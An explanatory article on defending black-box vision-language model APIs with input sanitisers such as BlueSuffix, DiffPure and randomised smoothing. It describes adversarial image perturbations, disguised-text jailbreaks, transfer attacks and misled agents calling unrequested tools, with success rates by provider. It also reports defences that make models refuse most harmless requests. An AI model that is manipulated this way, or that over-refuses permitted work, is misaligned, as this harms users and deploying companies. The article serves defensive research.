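# Defending black-box multimodal model APIs by sanitising each input once

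## Hosted multimodal models and the inputs that attack them

A multimodal model is an AI system that accepts more than one kind of input, such as text, images, audio or video. The most common kind is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Many companies that use a VLM send requests through a programming interface (API) to a model that a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs on its own servers. The provider does not share the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so the company can neither retrain the model nor look inside it. It can, however, alter a request before sending it. A sanitiser is a component that alters requests so that attacks fail and ordinary requests still work. The hosted model behind it is the target model. BlueSuffix, a defence published in 2025, assumes this level of access. What a sanitiser has to remove depends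 on how a VLM takes in its input and where in that input an attack can sit.

### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. To let it handle images, developers put an image encoder and a connector in front of it. The encoder turns pixels into numerical features, and the connector, usually a much smaller network, converts those features into the format of the embeddings.

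Providers publish little about the internals of their closed models, so the clearest accounts concern models with public weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen family. The encoder in Qwen2.5-VL cuts an image into patches with a stride of 14 pixels, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). The connector then merges each 2×2 block of neighbouring features into one visual token, a step the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes for the successor model. Each visual token in Qwen2.5-VL therefore covers 28×28 pixels, and a picture of 1,120×840 pixels becomes 40×30 = 1,200 tokens. These enter the language model's context, the sequence it processes before answering, "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). The model then attends to picture and text together, so the encoder's output can influence the answer much as typed words do.

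*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) divides a multimodal model's processing into three steps. Each input X_i passes through its own encoder, Z_i = E_i(X_i). A fusion step combines the results, Z = f(Z_1, …, Z_n), and a decoder produces the answer, Y = g(Z). An error in E_i affects every later step. Encoders are often pretrained on images alone, and these inherit the known weaknesses of image classifiers.

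Safety training may not reach the encoder either. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* that developers commonly freeze the encoder while they tune the connector and the language model, and that this tuning can also weaken refusals the language model had already learned. The Qwen3-VL developers, however, trained all three parts together after a first stage that trained only the connector.

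### What a request contains and who writes it

A typical API request contains a system prompt (standing instructions from the company that built the application), the conversation so far, the newest message, any images, and settings such as the maximum answer length. The company writes only part of this content, but its software assembles the whole request, so that software is a natural place to run a sanitiser.

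In a chat application, the user supplies both the text and the image, so anyone attacking the model is probably the user. An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a calendar, also reads material from strangers, including web pages, product photos and emailed invoices. The user and the company both want the model to read an image accurately, but the person who made it may not. Jain and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Fu and colleagues in which altered images led a tool-using model to call tools that the user's harmless text had not asked for. They also cite Gu and colleagues (2024), who showed that a single image could jailbreak a large population of agents.

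### What carries the attack

An adversarial input is designed to make a model produce an output it should not. For a sanitiser, it is useful to sort these inputs by what carries the attack, because each carrier needs a different repair.

An attacker can use an optimisation procedure to compute small pixel changes that shift what the encoder extracts from a picture but leave it looking normal to a person. Ye and colleagues explain that images suit this attack because an image is a point in a continuous space with a very large number of dimensions, whereas text comes in discrete units, so an attacker can only swap one token for another. The 1,120×840 picture above has about 2.8 million colour values, and the attacker can adjust every one of them. A sanitiser has to destroy the pattern these changes form while preserving the picture itself.

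Some attacks alter or disguise the text of a harmful request so that a safety-trained model is less likely to recognise it. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists misspellings, synonyms, invented scenarios and encodings among the disguises. These attacks don't need to change the image, so cleaning it doesn't stop them, and the sanitiser has to work on the wording.

The remaining kind of attack input is an image that openly shows harmful words or objects, such as a photograph of a written instruction. Even a perfect noise filter would leave it unchanged, because the harmful content is what a person sees in the image and there is no hidden pattern to remove.

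A single request can combine these carriers. Jain and colleagues describe attacks in which the image and the text each look harmless alone but become harmful when the model processes them together.

### Budgets, universal perturbations and transfer

Researchers limit pixel attacks with a perturbation budget, the most an attacker may change any pixel. If δ is the change and ε the budget, the usual condition is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no single change in the image exceeds ε. Digital images normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. The limit is about 6% at 16/255 and 12.5% at 32/255, where changes become much easier to see. This condition describes faint changes spread over the whole picture. Stickers and patches alter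 a few pixels completely, so researchers measure them by the number of pixels changed instead.

In the basic attack, the attacker computes a new δ for every picture. A universal perturbation is a single δ, or a single finished image, that works across many pictures or requests. Jain and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues (2023) in which one adversarial image served as a broadly effective jailbreak. A universal perturbation requires heavy computation only once, and people who could never have done that computation can reuse the result.

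The standard way to compute the perturbation requires gradients, which measure how the output changes with each pixel, and a hosted model does not expose them. The attacker can estimate the gradients by sending many queries, or can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, an open model used in place of the target, and then send the image to the API. The second method, called transfer, works to the extent that different encoders have learned similar features. In the best-known early case, which Jain and colleagues describe, Dong and colleagues (2023) optimised images on open encoders and got Google's Bard to describe them wrongly.

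Attacks are usually less successful when transferred to a model other than the one they were computed on. According to *PDA* (2026), a defence paper that tested closed APIs with images computed on the open model LLaVA, black-box attacks, made without access to the target's internals, are generally weaker than attacks with full access. In *ADVEDM* (2025), which studies models that control physical agents, the success of two attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255 fell by roughly 20% and 30% on commercial models of the GPT-4o generation, compared with a setting in which the attacker had partial knowledge of the target.

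### Jailbreaking and misleading

Attacks on a VLM have one of two broad aims. A jailbreak tries to get harmful output, such as instructions that the provider has trained the model to refuse. The other kind of attack tries to make the model misread an input or take the wrong action, such as describing an object that is not there, approving a forged document, or pressing the wrong button on a web page. A filter that looks for harmful content will miss this second kind, because the question is harmless and the answer looks harmless even though it is wrong or serves someone other than the user.

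Of 65 works that Jain and colleagues characterise in detail, 21 target safety, 34 target whether the model reads its input correctly or follows the right instructions, and 11 concern tampering with training data. One work is counted twice.

### Success rates, judges and clean cost

The standard measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that obtain a response judged harmful. Since a test may produce hundreds of thousands of responses, the judge is usually another model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, had GPT-5 score each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counted scores of 4 and 5 as successes:

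ASR = (number of responses with score ≥ 4) / (number of all responses).

Refusals, warnings and general discussion of a topic did not count as successful attacks. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3, which classifies responses as safe or unsafe, for its main tests and asks GPT-4 a yes-or-no question about borderline cases. A vague but unpleasant answer could fail under one rule and succeed under the other, so ASRs from different papers may not measure the same thing. Partly for this reason, *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) replaces the single rate with scores on three dimensions.

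ASR can also be low because the model fails to read the words in a picture and so cannot follow them. Wang and colleagues therefore computed a second rate that excludes responses in which the model misunderstood the input. For misleading attacks, ASR is instead the share of inputs on which the model makes the error the attacker intended.

Any defence also makes the model less accurate or useful on ordinary inputs. If a model answers 80% of questions about untouched images correctly, and 77% with a sanitiser in front of it, the loss on clean inputs is 3 percentage points. Even a small loss like this can matter more than a large fall in ASR, because it applies to far more requests. If a service receives a million requests, of which a hundred are attacks, the sanitiser spoils about 30,000 answers to stop at most a hundred attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm one successful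 attack would do.

### How exposed current models are

The success of jailbreaks depends heavily on the provider. Wang and colleagues combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of framing the request, five kinds of accompanying image, and two ways of giving the instructions, typed or shown in the image. They sent all 16,320 combinations to each of 16 models. The average attack success rate was 2.17% for GPT-5, 8.96% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30.50% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 judged its own answers, so its figure warrants some caution. The prompts were fixed templates, and an attacker who adjusts each prompt to the model would probably do better. The test predates the flagship models of autumn 2026.

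The breakdown by carrier is more useful to a defender than the ranking. The verbal framing of a request made the largest difference, with more than 40 percentage points between the most and least successful framings. Instructions shown in an image succeeded 40.59% of the time, against 50.70% for typed ones, and the gap remained after the correction for misread images. Images whose content suited the request raised the ASR by 8 to 13 points over sending no image, while blank images, random noise and nature scenes raised it by at most 2.2 points. In these tests, the danger of an image came mostly from what it depicted. The benchmark does not include optimised pixel changes, so it does not measure their effect.

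Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, and other models, used established jailbreak attacks and reported safety scores, where higher is better. Under attacks combining images and text, GPT-5.2 scored 97.24%, Qwen3-VL 78.89%, Gemini 3 Pro 75.44% and Grok 4.1 Fast 68.34%. They write in their abstract that all models degrade substantially under attack, but in these image-and-text tests GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast both scored slightly higher under attack than on the ordinary benchmark. Under text-only attacks, GPT-5.2 scored only 54.26%. The two attack suites differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a defence should not clean images and neglect the prompt. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) also reports a wide spread between providers. Jailbreaks had negligible success on Claude models, but succeeded more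 than 30% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45.33% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

The evidence is older for jailbreaks that use pixel changes crafted on a surrogate model to attack a hosted one. *Seeing No Evil* reports average attack success rates of 17.0% for GPT-4o, 29.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, at a large perturbation budget of 32/255. Providers have since replaced all three models.

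Misleading a current model with pixel changes looks much easier than jailbreaking one. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on surrogate models and report success rates of 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. An earlier version of the attack had reached 40%, 40% and 85%. The attackers took these measurements themselves, and the attacks caused models to misread images, not to produce harmful text. The Claude family does well in the jailbreak tests above but very badly here, so a model's record of refusing harmful requests is a poor guide to whether it will read a perturbed image correctly.

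Comparing such numbers across papers remains difficult. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, observe that the research communities for text, image and vision-language attacks each have their own vocabulary, benchmarks and assumptions about the attacker. There is also far less published evidence for companies whose applications accept voice messages or video clips than for those that accept photographs. Of the 65 works in the survey by Jain and colleagues, 58 involve images or video, 9 involve audio, and only 4 target video specifically.

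## Defending a model that cannot be modified

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker and the defender can each do and know. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BlueSuffix*, give one for protecting a hosted VLM against jailbreaks. They make four assumptions:

- The defender cannot see or change the target model's parameters or internal structure.
- The defender has one opportunity to sanitise each input, with no second try after seeing the answer.
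- Attackers design their prompts secretly and independently, and may mix them with ordinary requests.
- The same defence plugs in front of different VLMs and their APIs.

They also want the sanitiser to preserve the model's performance on ordinary inputs, but their formula for the defender's goal leaves this requirement out.

### The two objectives

An attacker starts with an image x_v and a text x_t and wants the target model to give a harmful response y\*. Zhao and colleagues write the attacker's objective as

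max_A log p(y\* | A(x_v, x_t)),

where A is the attacker's alteration and p is the probability that the model replies with y\*. The logarithm of that probability is called the log-likelihood. The defender receives the altered pair (x_v\*, x_t\*) and chooses a sanitiser D that makes the same quantity as small as possible:

min_D log p(y\* | D(x_v\*, x_t\*)).

Taken literally, the defender can achieve this by deleting everything. If D replaces each request with a blank image and the word "hello", the model never sees the harmful request and will almost never answer it. The objective therefore needs a constraint, such as

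Q_0 − Q_D ≤ c,

where Q_0 is the share of ordinary requests that the model answers well without the sanitiser, Q_D is the share with it, and c is the largest clean cost the company will accept.

Real defences can come close to refusing every request. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested SAGE, a prompt that tells the model to check every request for harm, combined with an unrelated image attached to the request. On three Gemini models, this combination cut the attack success rate to 2% or less, but the models also refused 76% to 100% of harmless requests.

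The formula also includes p(y\* | ·), which the defender usually cannot measure because an API that returns only text does not reveal it. In addition, most harmful requests have many possible harmful answers, not a single y\*. To train the part of their defence that learns from the model's responses, Zhao and colleagues replaced the log-likelihood with a judge model's score, 1 for a harmless response and 0 for a harmful one, which requires only the response text. However, a refusal also scores 1, so the constraint on ordinary inputs is still necessary.

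### The attacker may have more access than the defender

"Black-box" describes what one party knows about a model, and the attacker and the defender can know different things. Ye and colleagues define a black-box party as one that has only input-output pairs, (x, f(x)). A white-box party also has the model's parameters, architecture and gradients.

In the BlueSuffix experiments, the defender has only black-box access to the target model, but the attackers who made the adversarial images had full access to open models. When the target was LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 or InstructBLIP, they could use the target's own gradients. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, they computed the images on these open models and transferred them. One image attack succeeded 42.5% to 57.5% of the time on the undefended open models, but only 2.5% to 10% on undefended Gemini. Some of this gap may come from Gemini's stronger refusals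 rather than the attackers' lack of access. Either way, a defence that does well in front of a hosted model was probably tested against weaker image attacks than one tested on open models.

### What the defender can still do

A company without access to the model still controls everything that goes in and comes out. It can:

- change the input, by purifying the image or rewriting the text;
- add instructions, such as a system prompt about harmful requests;
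- check the answer and withhold it if it is harmful;
- query the model in advance to learn how it responds to test prompts;
- train a sanitiser on a surrogate and use it in front of the target.

BlueSuffix relies on the last of these for the component that learns from responses. Zhao and colleagues trained that component only on LLaVA's answers, then placed it in front of other models, including Gemini.

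Added instructions are cheap, but they can make a model refuse more harmless requests from ordinary users. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, SAGE raised the refusal rate on harmless text prompts from 4% to 59% for GPT-4o-mini and from 3% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Checking the answer takes more queries. ECSO, another of the defences tested, prompts the target model to check whether its own answer was harmful. If the model flags the answer, ECSO has it describe the image and then answer again from the description alone. This takes two to four calls per request, which a strict one-shot defence does not allow. ECSO also depends on the model detecting its own harmful output. The attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 83% both with and without ECSO when harmful requests were disguised as code and sent without an image.

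A defender with full access to a model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of unsafe requests and suitable replies. The defender can also use adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks computed against it. Another option is to read the model's activations, the intermediate values inside the network, to detect or steer away from a harmful answer while the model is producing it.

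Defences with more access to a model do not always protect it better. Zhao and colleagues compared several defences on LLaVA against BAP, an attack that alters both image and text and succeeded 61.0% of the time without a defence. Adversarial training that addresses only text reduced this to 46.6% (R2D2) and 41.9% (CAT). VLGuard, which fine-tunes the model on safety examples containing images, reduced it to 21.7%, and BlueSuffix reduced it to below 5%. The comparison favours BlueSuffix, because its developers trained one component on BAP prompts from the same benchmark. VLGuard's results also varied greatly between attacks. It reduced the success rate of one image attack from 57.5% to 10%, but that of AutoDAN, a text attack, only from 80% to 71%.

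### Denoised Smoothing

Researchers had protected commercial vision APIs from the outside before hosted VLMs became common. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) placed a trained denoiser in front of image classifiers they could not modify. Unlike most sanitisers, their method provides a certificate, a proof that no change smaller than a certain size can alter the label predicted for a given image.

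The method builds on randomised smoothing, for which Cohen and colleagues had proved a tight guarantee in 2019. The defender makes many copies of an image x, adds fresh random noise to each one, classifies them all and takes the most common label:

g(x) = argmax_c P[f(x + δ) = c], with δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here f is the original classifier, c is a label, and σ sets the strength of the noise δ. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts slightly too. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can change only a little. If the leading label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the winner stays the same for every change smaller than

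R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.32. The formula measures a change by its ℓ2 norm: square the change to every colour value, add up the squares and take the square root.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so p_A is low and the guarantee is weak or absent. Salman and colleagues therefore cleaned each noisy copy with a denoiser before classifying it. The denoiser and the classifier together form another classifier, so the formula still holds. The denoiser only has to remove noise that the defender added and whose distribution the defender knows, so it does not have to find the attacker's perturbation.

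Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser both to restore the image and to make a classifier give the restored image its original label. The second goal requires the classifier's gradients. A provider can compute these from its own model, while for API users, Salman and colleagues computed them from surrogate models. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images whose predicted label is correct and provably stays the same under any perturbation within a given radius.

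| Test | No denoiser | Denoiser trained on surrogates | Denoiser trained with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, radius 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | 7% | 45% | 56% |

Lack of access to the classifier's gradients lowered results by 2 percentage points on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, and by 11 on CIFAR-10, which consists of very small pictures in ten categories. Retraining the classifier itself on noisy images gave 52% on ImageNet, so being unable to modify the classifier lowered results there much more than being unable to see its gradients.

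Salman and colleagues then applied the method to four commercial services, from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, using 100 ImageNet images and 100 noisy copies of each. The denoisers gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing alone on all four, although the researchers knew nothing about the models behind the services.

Such a certificate requires many queries. Even if all 100 copies receive the same label, the defender can conclude only with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least about 0.933, which limits the radius to about 0.375 when σ = 0.25. If 10,000 copies all agree, the limit rises to about 0.80. A company that pays for each query would therefore pay 100 or 10,000 times as much.

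The radii are also small compared with the perturbation budgets used in attacks on VLMs. A 224×224 image has 150,528 colour values. Changing each value by one step (1/255) gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5, and changing each by 8/255 gives about 12.2. A certificate with radius 0.5 therefore covers neither change.

Better denoisers have improved the results on classification. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a publicly available diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures, and reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 without training anything. They also used a much stronger classifier than the one in the table, so the improvement is not all due to the denoiser. A single denoising step worked better for them than the usual long sequence. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing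 Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes this to errors that build up over many steps and move the result away from the original image.

The defender could avoid the extra queries by sending one denoised copy, but would then lose the vote and the certificate. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested this use of diffusion denoising on DINOv2, an open vision model, in *Beyond Classification*. Strong noise stopped the attacks they tried but reduced performance on clean images by 14% to 33% in classification, segmentation and image retrieval, and by up to 57% in depth estimation. Weak noise left clean performance almost unchanged, but classification accuracy still fell to 2.2% under one attack.

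### From labels to free text

A certificate for labels depends on many noisy copies receiving exactly the same label. A VLM writes a sentence instead, and a vocabulary of T tokens with a maximum length of L allows about T^L possible answers. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that treating each answer as its own class makes smoothing useless. "The cat is asleep" and "The cat is sleeping" would count as votes for different labels, and no answer would get a majority.

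A judge model restores a small set of labels by classifying each answer as harmful or harmless. If most answers to noisy copies of the image are judged harmless, the usual formula gives a radius within which the majority verdict stays harmless. The guarantee covers only this verdict, so the wording or accuracy of the answer can still change.

The judge makes mistakes, and Seferis and colleagues correct for them. If q is the share of answers it calls harmless and ε its error rate, the true share is

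p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, p is about 0.944. They conclude that a defender who does not know ε can safely use q, as long as q is above 0.5 and ε is below 0.5. But the derivation assumes the judge makes both kinds of error at the same rate. A judge that often passes harmful answers but rarely rejects harmless ones would make q, and therefore the radius, too large.

The method was tested on LLaVA 1.6 with adversarial images and harmful prompts. Using 100 noisy copies of each image instead of 10,000 kept about half of the certified radius, and processing the 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four data-centre GPUs. Certification failed for at least one prompt because the model's answers were mostly harmful even with the noise. The method holds the text fixed, so it does not defend against an attacker who changes the wording.

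In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) cover changes to both image and text, but they certify a separate safety filter, which a company could run in front of a hosted model without any access to that model. They show that separate certificates for the image and the text do not amount to a joint one, because two changes can each stay within their own limit and still change the filter's decision when combined.

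The main test used 400 pairs in which the image and the text each looked safe alone but were unsafe together. The method could certify the unsafe verdict for 38% of them against an image change of radius 0.5 plus three added tokens. With five or more added tokens, it could certify almost none, and five tokens is only a few words. Each input required 10,000 noisy copies and about 500 seconds on a modern GPU. The smoothed filter flags an input when the estimated chance of an unsafe verdict exceeds 0.0046%, so a handful of unsafe verdicts among the 10,000 copies is enough. This low threshold makes it harder for an attacker to get an unsafe input through, but it also means that a few mistaken verdicts can flag an ordinary input.

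No available certificate covers a hosted VLM from its input to its written answer. Jain and colleagues similarly conclude that guarantees apply to individual components such as the image encoder, but largely do not cover fusion, text generation or instruction-following.

### A provider defending its own model

A provider such as Google or Anthropic can retrain its own model, read its activations and train a sanitiser on its true gradients, so treating the model as a black box is a choice. The provider can have good reasons for this choice. Salman and colleagues mention one that wants to offer a robust version of its API without maintaining, retraining and validating two separate models. But a provider that reports only black-box results has not shown how well it could protect the model with the access it has.

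### An API that returns log-probabilities

An API may return not only text but also log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens. The defender is still black-box by the definition of Ye and colleagues, since these numbers are outputs, but has much more to work with. The log-likelihood of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log p(y\* | x) = Σ_i log p(y\*_i | x, y\*_1, …, y\*_{i−1}).

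To calculate this for a chosen y\*, the defender needs an API that scores text supplied by the user. If the API scores only the tokens that the model generated, the defender can still see, for example, how likely the opening words of a refusal were. These probabilities are more informative than a verdict of 0 or 1. One query may be enough to show that a sanitiser lowers the chance of a harmful answer from 40% to 10%, whereas a defender who sees only text would need dozens of sampled answers. An attacker with direct access to the same API gets the same information.

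There is little evidence on the value of confidence scores. The four commercial classifiers in the Denoised Smoothing experiment returned them, but Salman and colleagues used only the highest-ranked label.

### A provider with undisclosed filters

A defender may not know exactly what it is querying, because the provider can run its own filters before or after the model and the API user sees only the combined result. When Zhang and colleagues sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 harmful requests disguised as code, the API returned empty answers to 82% to 93% of the prompts, whichever defence they used. They attribute this to Anthropic's content filter. They excluded these results from their analysis because the attack success rate was already close to zero, so no defence could lower it much.

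A provider's hidden filter can make a sanitiser look weaker than it is. Suppose an attack would succeed 60% of the time on the model alone, and the filter blocks 90% of those successes. The company then measures a 6% success rate. A sanitiser that halves this rate lowers it by only 3 percentage points, although it might have lowered it by 30 points on the unfiltered model.

A filter can also make a simple sanitiser look stronger. In the BlueSuffix tests, purifying the image alone reduced BAP's success rate from 41.0% to 2.7% on Gemini, but only from 61.0% to 32.5% on LLaVA. Zhao and colleagues attribute the strong results on Gemini to its better safety mechanism. An outsider cannot tell whether that mechanism comes from the model's training or a separate filter.

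The same uncertainty applies when a defence makes a model handle harmless inputs less well. When Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated image to harmless prompts, refusals rose from 3% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 22% to 79% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A company that saw refusals rise this much after changing its inputs would not know which part of the provider's system had caused the increase.

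A defender can partly work around the problem by repeating the test on open models without any filter. Zhang and colleagues did this for their main finding, that ECSO works much better against disguised text when an unrelated image accompanies it. On three open models, the image lowered the attack success rate under ECSO by 7 to 46 percentage points, so the effect does not require a provider's filter. But the effect varied so much between models that the company would still have to measure it on the hosted service it uses.

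## One chance to sanitise each input

Zhao and colleagues assume that the defender "only has a one-shot opportunity to sanitize any potential jailbreak inputs". They do not define this further, except to add that it makes their defence efficient to deploy in front of different models and APIs. The phrase has at least three possible meanings:

- One pass over the input: the sanitiser processes each request once and never processes its own output again.
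- One call to the target model: each request from a user leads to one request to the API.
- No use of the answer: the target model's answer has no effect on how the defence handles that request.

BlueSuffix satisfies all three in operation, but many other defences satisfy only one or two.

Passes are harder to count than calls to the target model, which appear on the provider's bill. BlueSuffix, for example, cleans images with DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture over a series of small steps and then removes it over another series. Someone could count this as one pass or many, but the company pays the provider the same amount either way.

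### Four test cases

A sanitiser can call other models while the target model still receives only one call. For every request, BlueSuffix uses GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rewrite the text and a fine-tuned GPT-2 to write a suffix to add to it. If GPT-4o does the rewriting, the company pays for two commercial calls per request, and the user waits for both.

A defence could also clean an image several times, with different random noise each time, and take a majority vote. Voting on the target model's answers uses those answers and requires one call per copy. If a local model instead compares the cleaned copies and the defence sends only one, the target model receives a single call.

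An output filter checks the target model's answer and withholds it if it is harmful. This takes only one call to the model but uses its answer, so whether it counts as one-shot depends on the definition. If the filter has the target model try again, it also needs more than one call.

Sanitising each input once is harder in a conversation, because an API request normally contains the whole conversation so far. Every later turn therefore sends the first message to the target model again. A sanitiser that cleans the whole request each time will clean that message repeatedly, and if the sanitiser is randomised, the wording will change between turns. A sanitiser that cleans only the newest message avoids this, but it cannot recognise a harmful request split across several harmless-looking messages. For example, a user could ask which products are in a photograph, then what two of them contain,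 and finally what happens when someone mixes them.

A compromise is to store the cleaned version of each old message and let the sanitiser read the whole conversation while it cleans the newest one. The sanitiser would then read the target model's earlier answers, so a ban on using answers would only make sense for the answer to the current request. BlueSuffix's definitions cover only one image and one text, which leaves this choice to the company.

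For a company that pays per call, the most practical definition of one-shot is one call to the target model per request, with no retry after the answer arrives. This definition allows helper models and an output filter that can only withhold an answer.

### Calls per request

In *TAIJI*, Yin, Qi and colleagues (2025) describe a defence that picks a key phrase out of the request and tells the target model to check it for harm before answering. They present its use of a single query as a main advantage, and argue that defences with several queries are poorly suited to safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving. In some of their tests, however, people chose the key phrases by hand, so the process was not always fully automatic.

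The table compares these defences with several that query the target model repeatedly. N is the number of altered copies, which the defender chooses.

| Defence | What it does with a request | Calls to the target model | Uses the answer | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Cleans the image | 1 | No | Yes |
| Safety prompt | Adds standing instructions | 1 | No | Yes |
| BlueSuffix | Cleans the image, rewrites the text, adds a suffix | 1 | No | Yes |
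| TAIJI | Adds a warning about a key phrase | 1 | No | Yes |
| Output filter | Withholds harmful answers | 1 | Yes | Yes, if it never retries |
| SmoothLLM | Alters the text N times and votes | N | Yes | No |
| SmoothVLM | Alters the image N times and votes | N | Yes | No |
| JailGuard | Compares the answers to N variants | N or more | Yes | No |
| ECSO | Has the model check its answer and perhaps answer again | 2 to 4 | Yes | No |

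### How SmoothLLM and JailGuard use repeated queries

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues published in 2023, applies the vote from randomised smoothing to characters instead of pixels:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Change a random share of the characters in each copy.
3. Send every copy to the target model.
4. Judge whether each answer shows a successful jailbreak.
5. Take the majority verdict and return one of the answers that agree with it.

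Some text attacks add a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. Changing a few characters tends to stop the string from working, but a model can usually still understand an ordinary question with some typos.

The benefit of the vote depends on how often the attack survives these changes. If an attack succeeds on an altered copy with probability p and N is odd, the probability that it wins the vote is

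P = Σ_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N−k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. With p = 0.2, the attack succeeds 20% of the time against one altered copy, 5.8% against a vote of five and 1.2% against a vote of eleven. With p = 0.6, a vote of eleven raises its success from 60% to 75%. Voting therefore helps only against attacks that fail on most of the altered copies. A harmful request in fluent language, such as one with an invented scenario, would probably survive a few typing errors.

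SmoothVLM does the same with images. It alters random pixels in N copies of the picture and votes on the answers.

JailGuard, also from 2023, generates variants of an input, sends them to the target model and reports an attack if the answers differ in meaning by more than a threshold, as Yin and colleagues describe it. Suppose it makes eight variants of a jailbreak prompt. Some changes may break the attack, so that the model refuses five variants and complies with three. An ordinary question, such as which breed of dog a photograph shows, should get much the same answer all eight times.

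The method can miss an attack that works on all eight variants, because the answers then agree. This helps explain why Zhao and colleagues criticise JailGuard for depending heavily on the target model's original safety training. If the model never refuses, the method has no disagreement to detect. It may also raise false alarms when a harmless request has many good answers, since eight poems about the same photograph, for example, can differ a lot.

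### What a one-shot defender gives up

A defender with one call per input cannot take a majority vote over several answers, so an attack that gets through the sanitiser one time in five succeeds one time in five. The defender also cannot detect an attack by comparing the target model's answers, or correct the input after a harmful answer. At most, an output filter can withhold that answer. The attacker, however, can often resend a failed request.

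In return, the company pays for one call instead of N. The waiting time saved depends on which defence is being compared. SmoothLLM and JailGuard can send their copies at the same time, so the user may not wait much longer than for one call. ECSO runs its steps one after another, so the user has to wait for each step in turn.

The company could recover some of the lost information by running JailGuard's comparison on a small open model and then calling the hosted model once. But the comparison would only show how the open model reacts to the variants. An attack that fails on a weak model may still work on a strong one, for instance because only the strong one can decode a disguised request.

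### The queries used in training

A sanitiser that makes one call per request may have needed thousands of calls during its development. Zhao and colleagues trained the suffix generator in BlueSuffix by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. For each training prompt, the generator writes a suffix, the target model answers the prompt with that suffix, and GPT-4o judges whether the answer is harmful. Training then makes the generator more likely to write suffixes that lead to harmless answers. A penalty keeps the generator close to the original GPT-2, partly to stop it from writing the same suffix every time.

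Training stopped when the expected safety score passed 0.95, after about 300 epochs. That is about 9,600 calls to the target model if an epoch is a single batch of 32 prompts, or about 504,000 if it covers all 1,680 questions in the benchmark. The judge has to read one answer for each call.

Zhao and colleagues trained on the open model LLaVA, so they didn't have to pay a provider for the target calls. A company that wanted to train on its own hosted model would have to pay for them, and might have to pay again after the provider changed the model. It would also have to send the provider thousands of harmful prompts. The one-shot assumption restricts only what the defender can do with a live request, not this preparation.

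### Sanitising and detecting

A detector refuses a request if it classifies the input as an attack, whereas a sanitiser changes the input and sends it on to the model. Their errors have different effects.

When a detector raises a false alarm, an ordinary user gets no answer, but knows that something went wrong and can rephrase the question. A sanitiser that changes an ordinary request too much may cause the target model to give a wrong answer that looks normal. For example, if the sanitiser removes a faint line from a medical scan, neither the user nor the target model can detect that the line was there.

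An attack that gets past a detector reaches the target model unchanged, and only the model's own training can stop it. A sanitiser alters the attacks it fails to stop, which often weakens them but can also strengthen them. Zhao and colleagues found that their text purifier, used without the suffix generator, sometimes turned a prompt into a more effective jailbreak.

They argue that sanitising is better because JailGuard and CIDER, another detector, can only reject malicious prompts and cannot help the model respond normally to them. This matters little for a jailbreak typed by the user, since the proper response is usually a refusal. It matters much more when an honest user passes on an image that someone else has altered. If an agent receives an invoice with an adversarial perturbation, a detector stops the work, while a successful sanitiser lets the agent read the invoice correctly.

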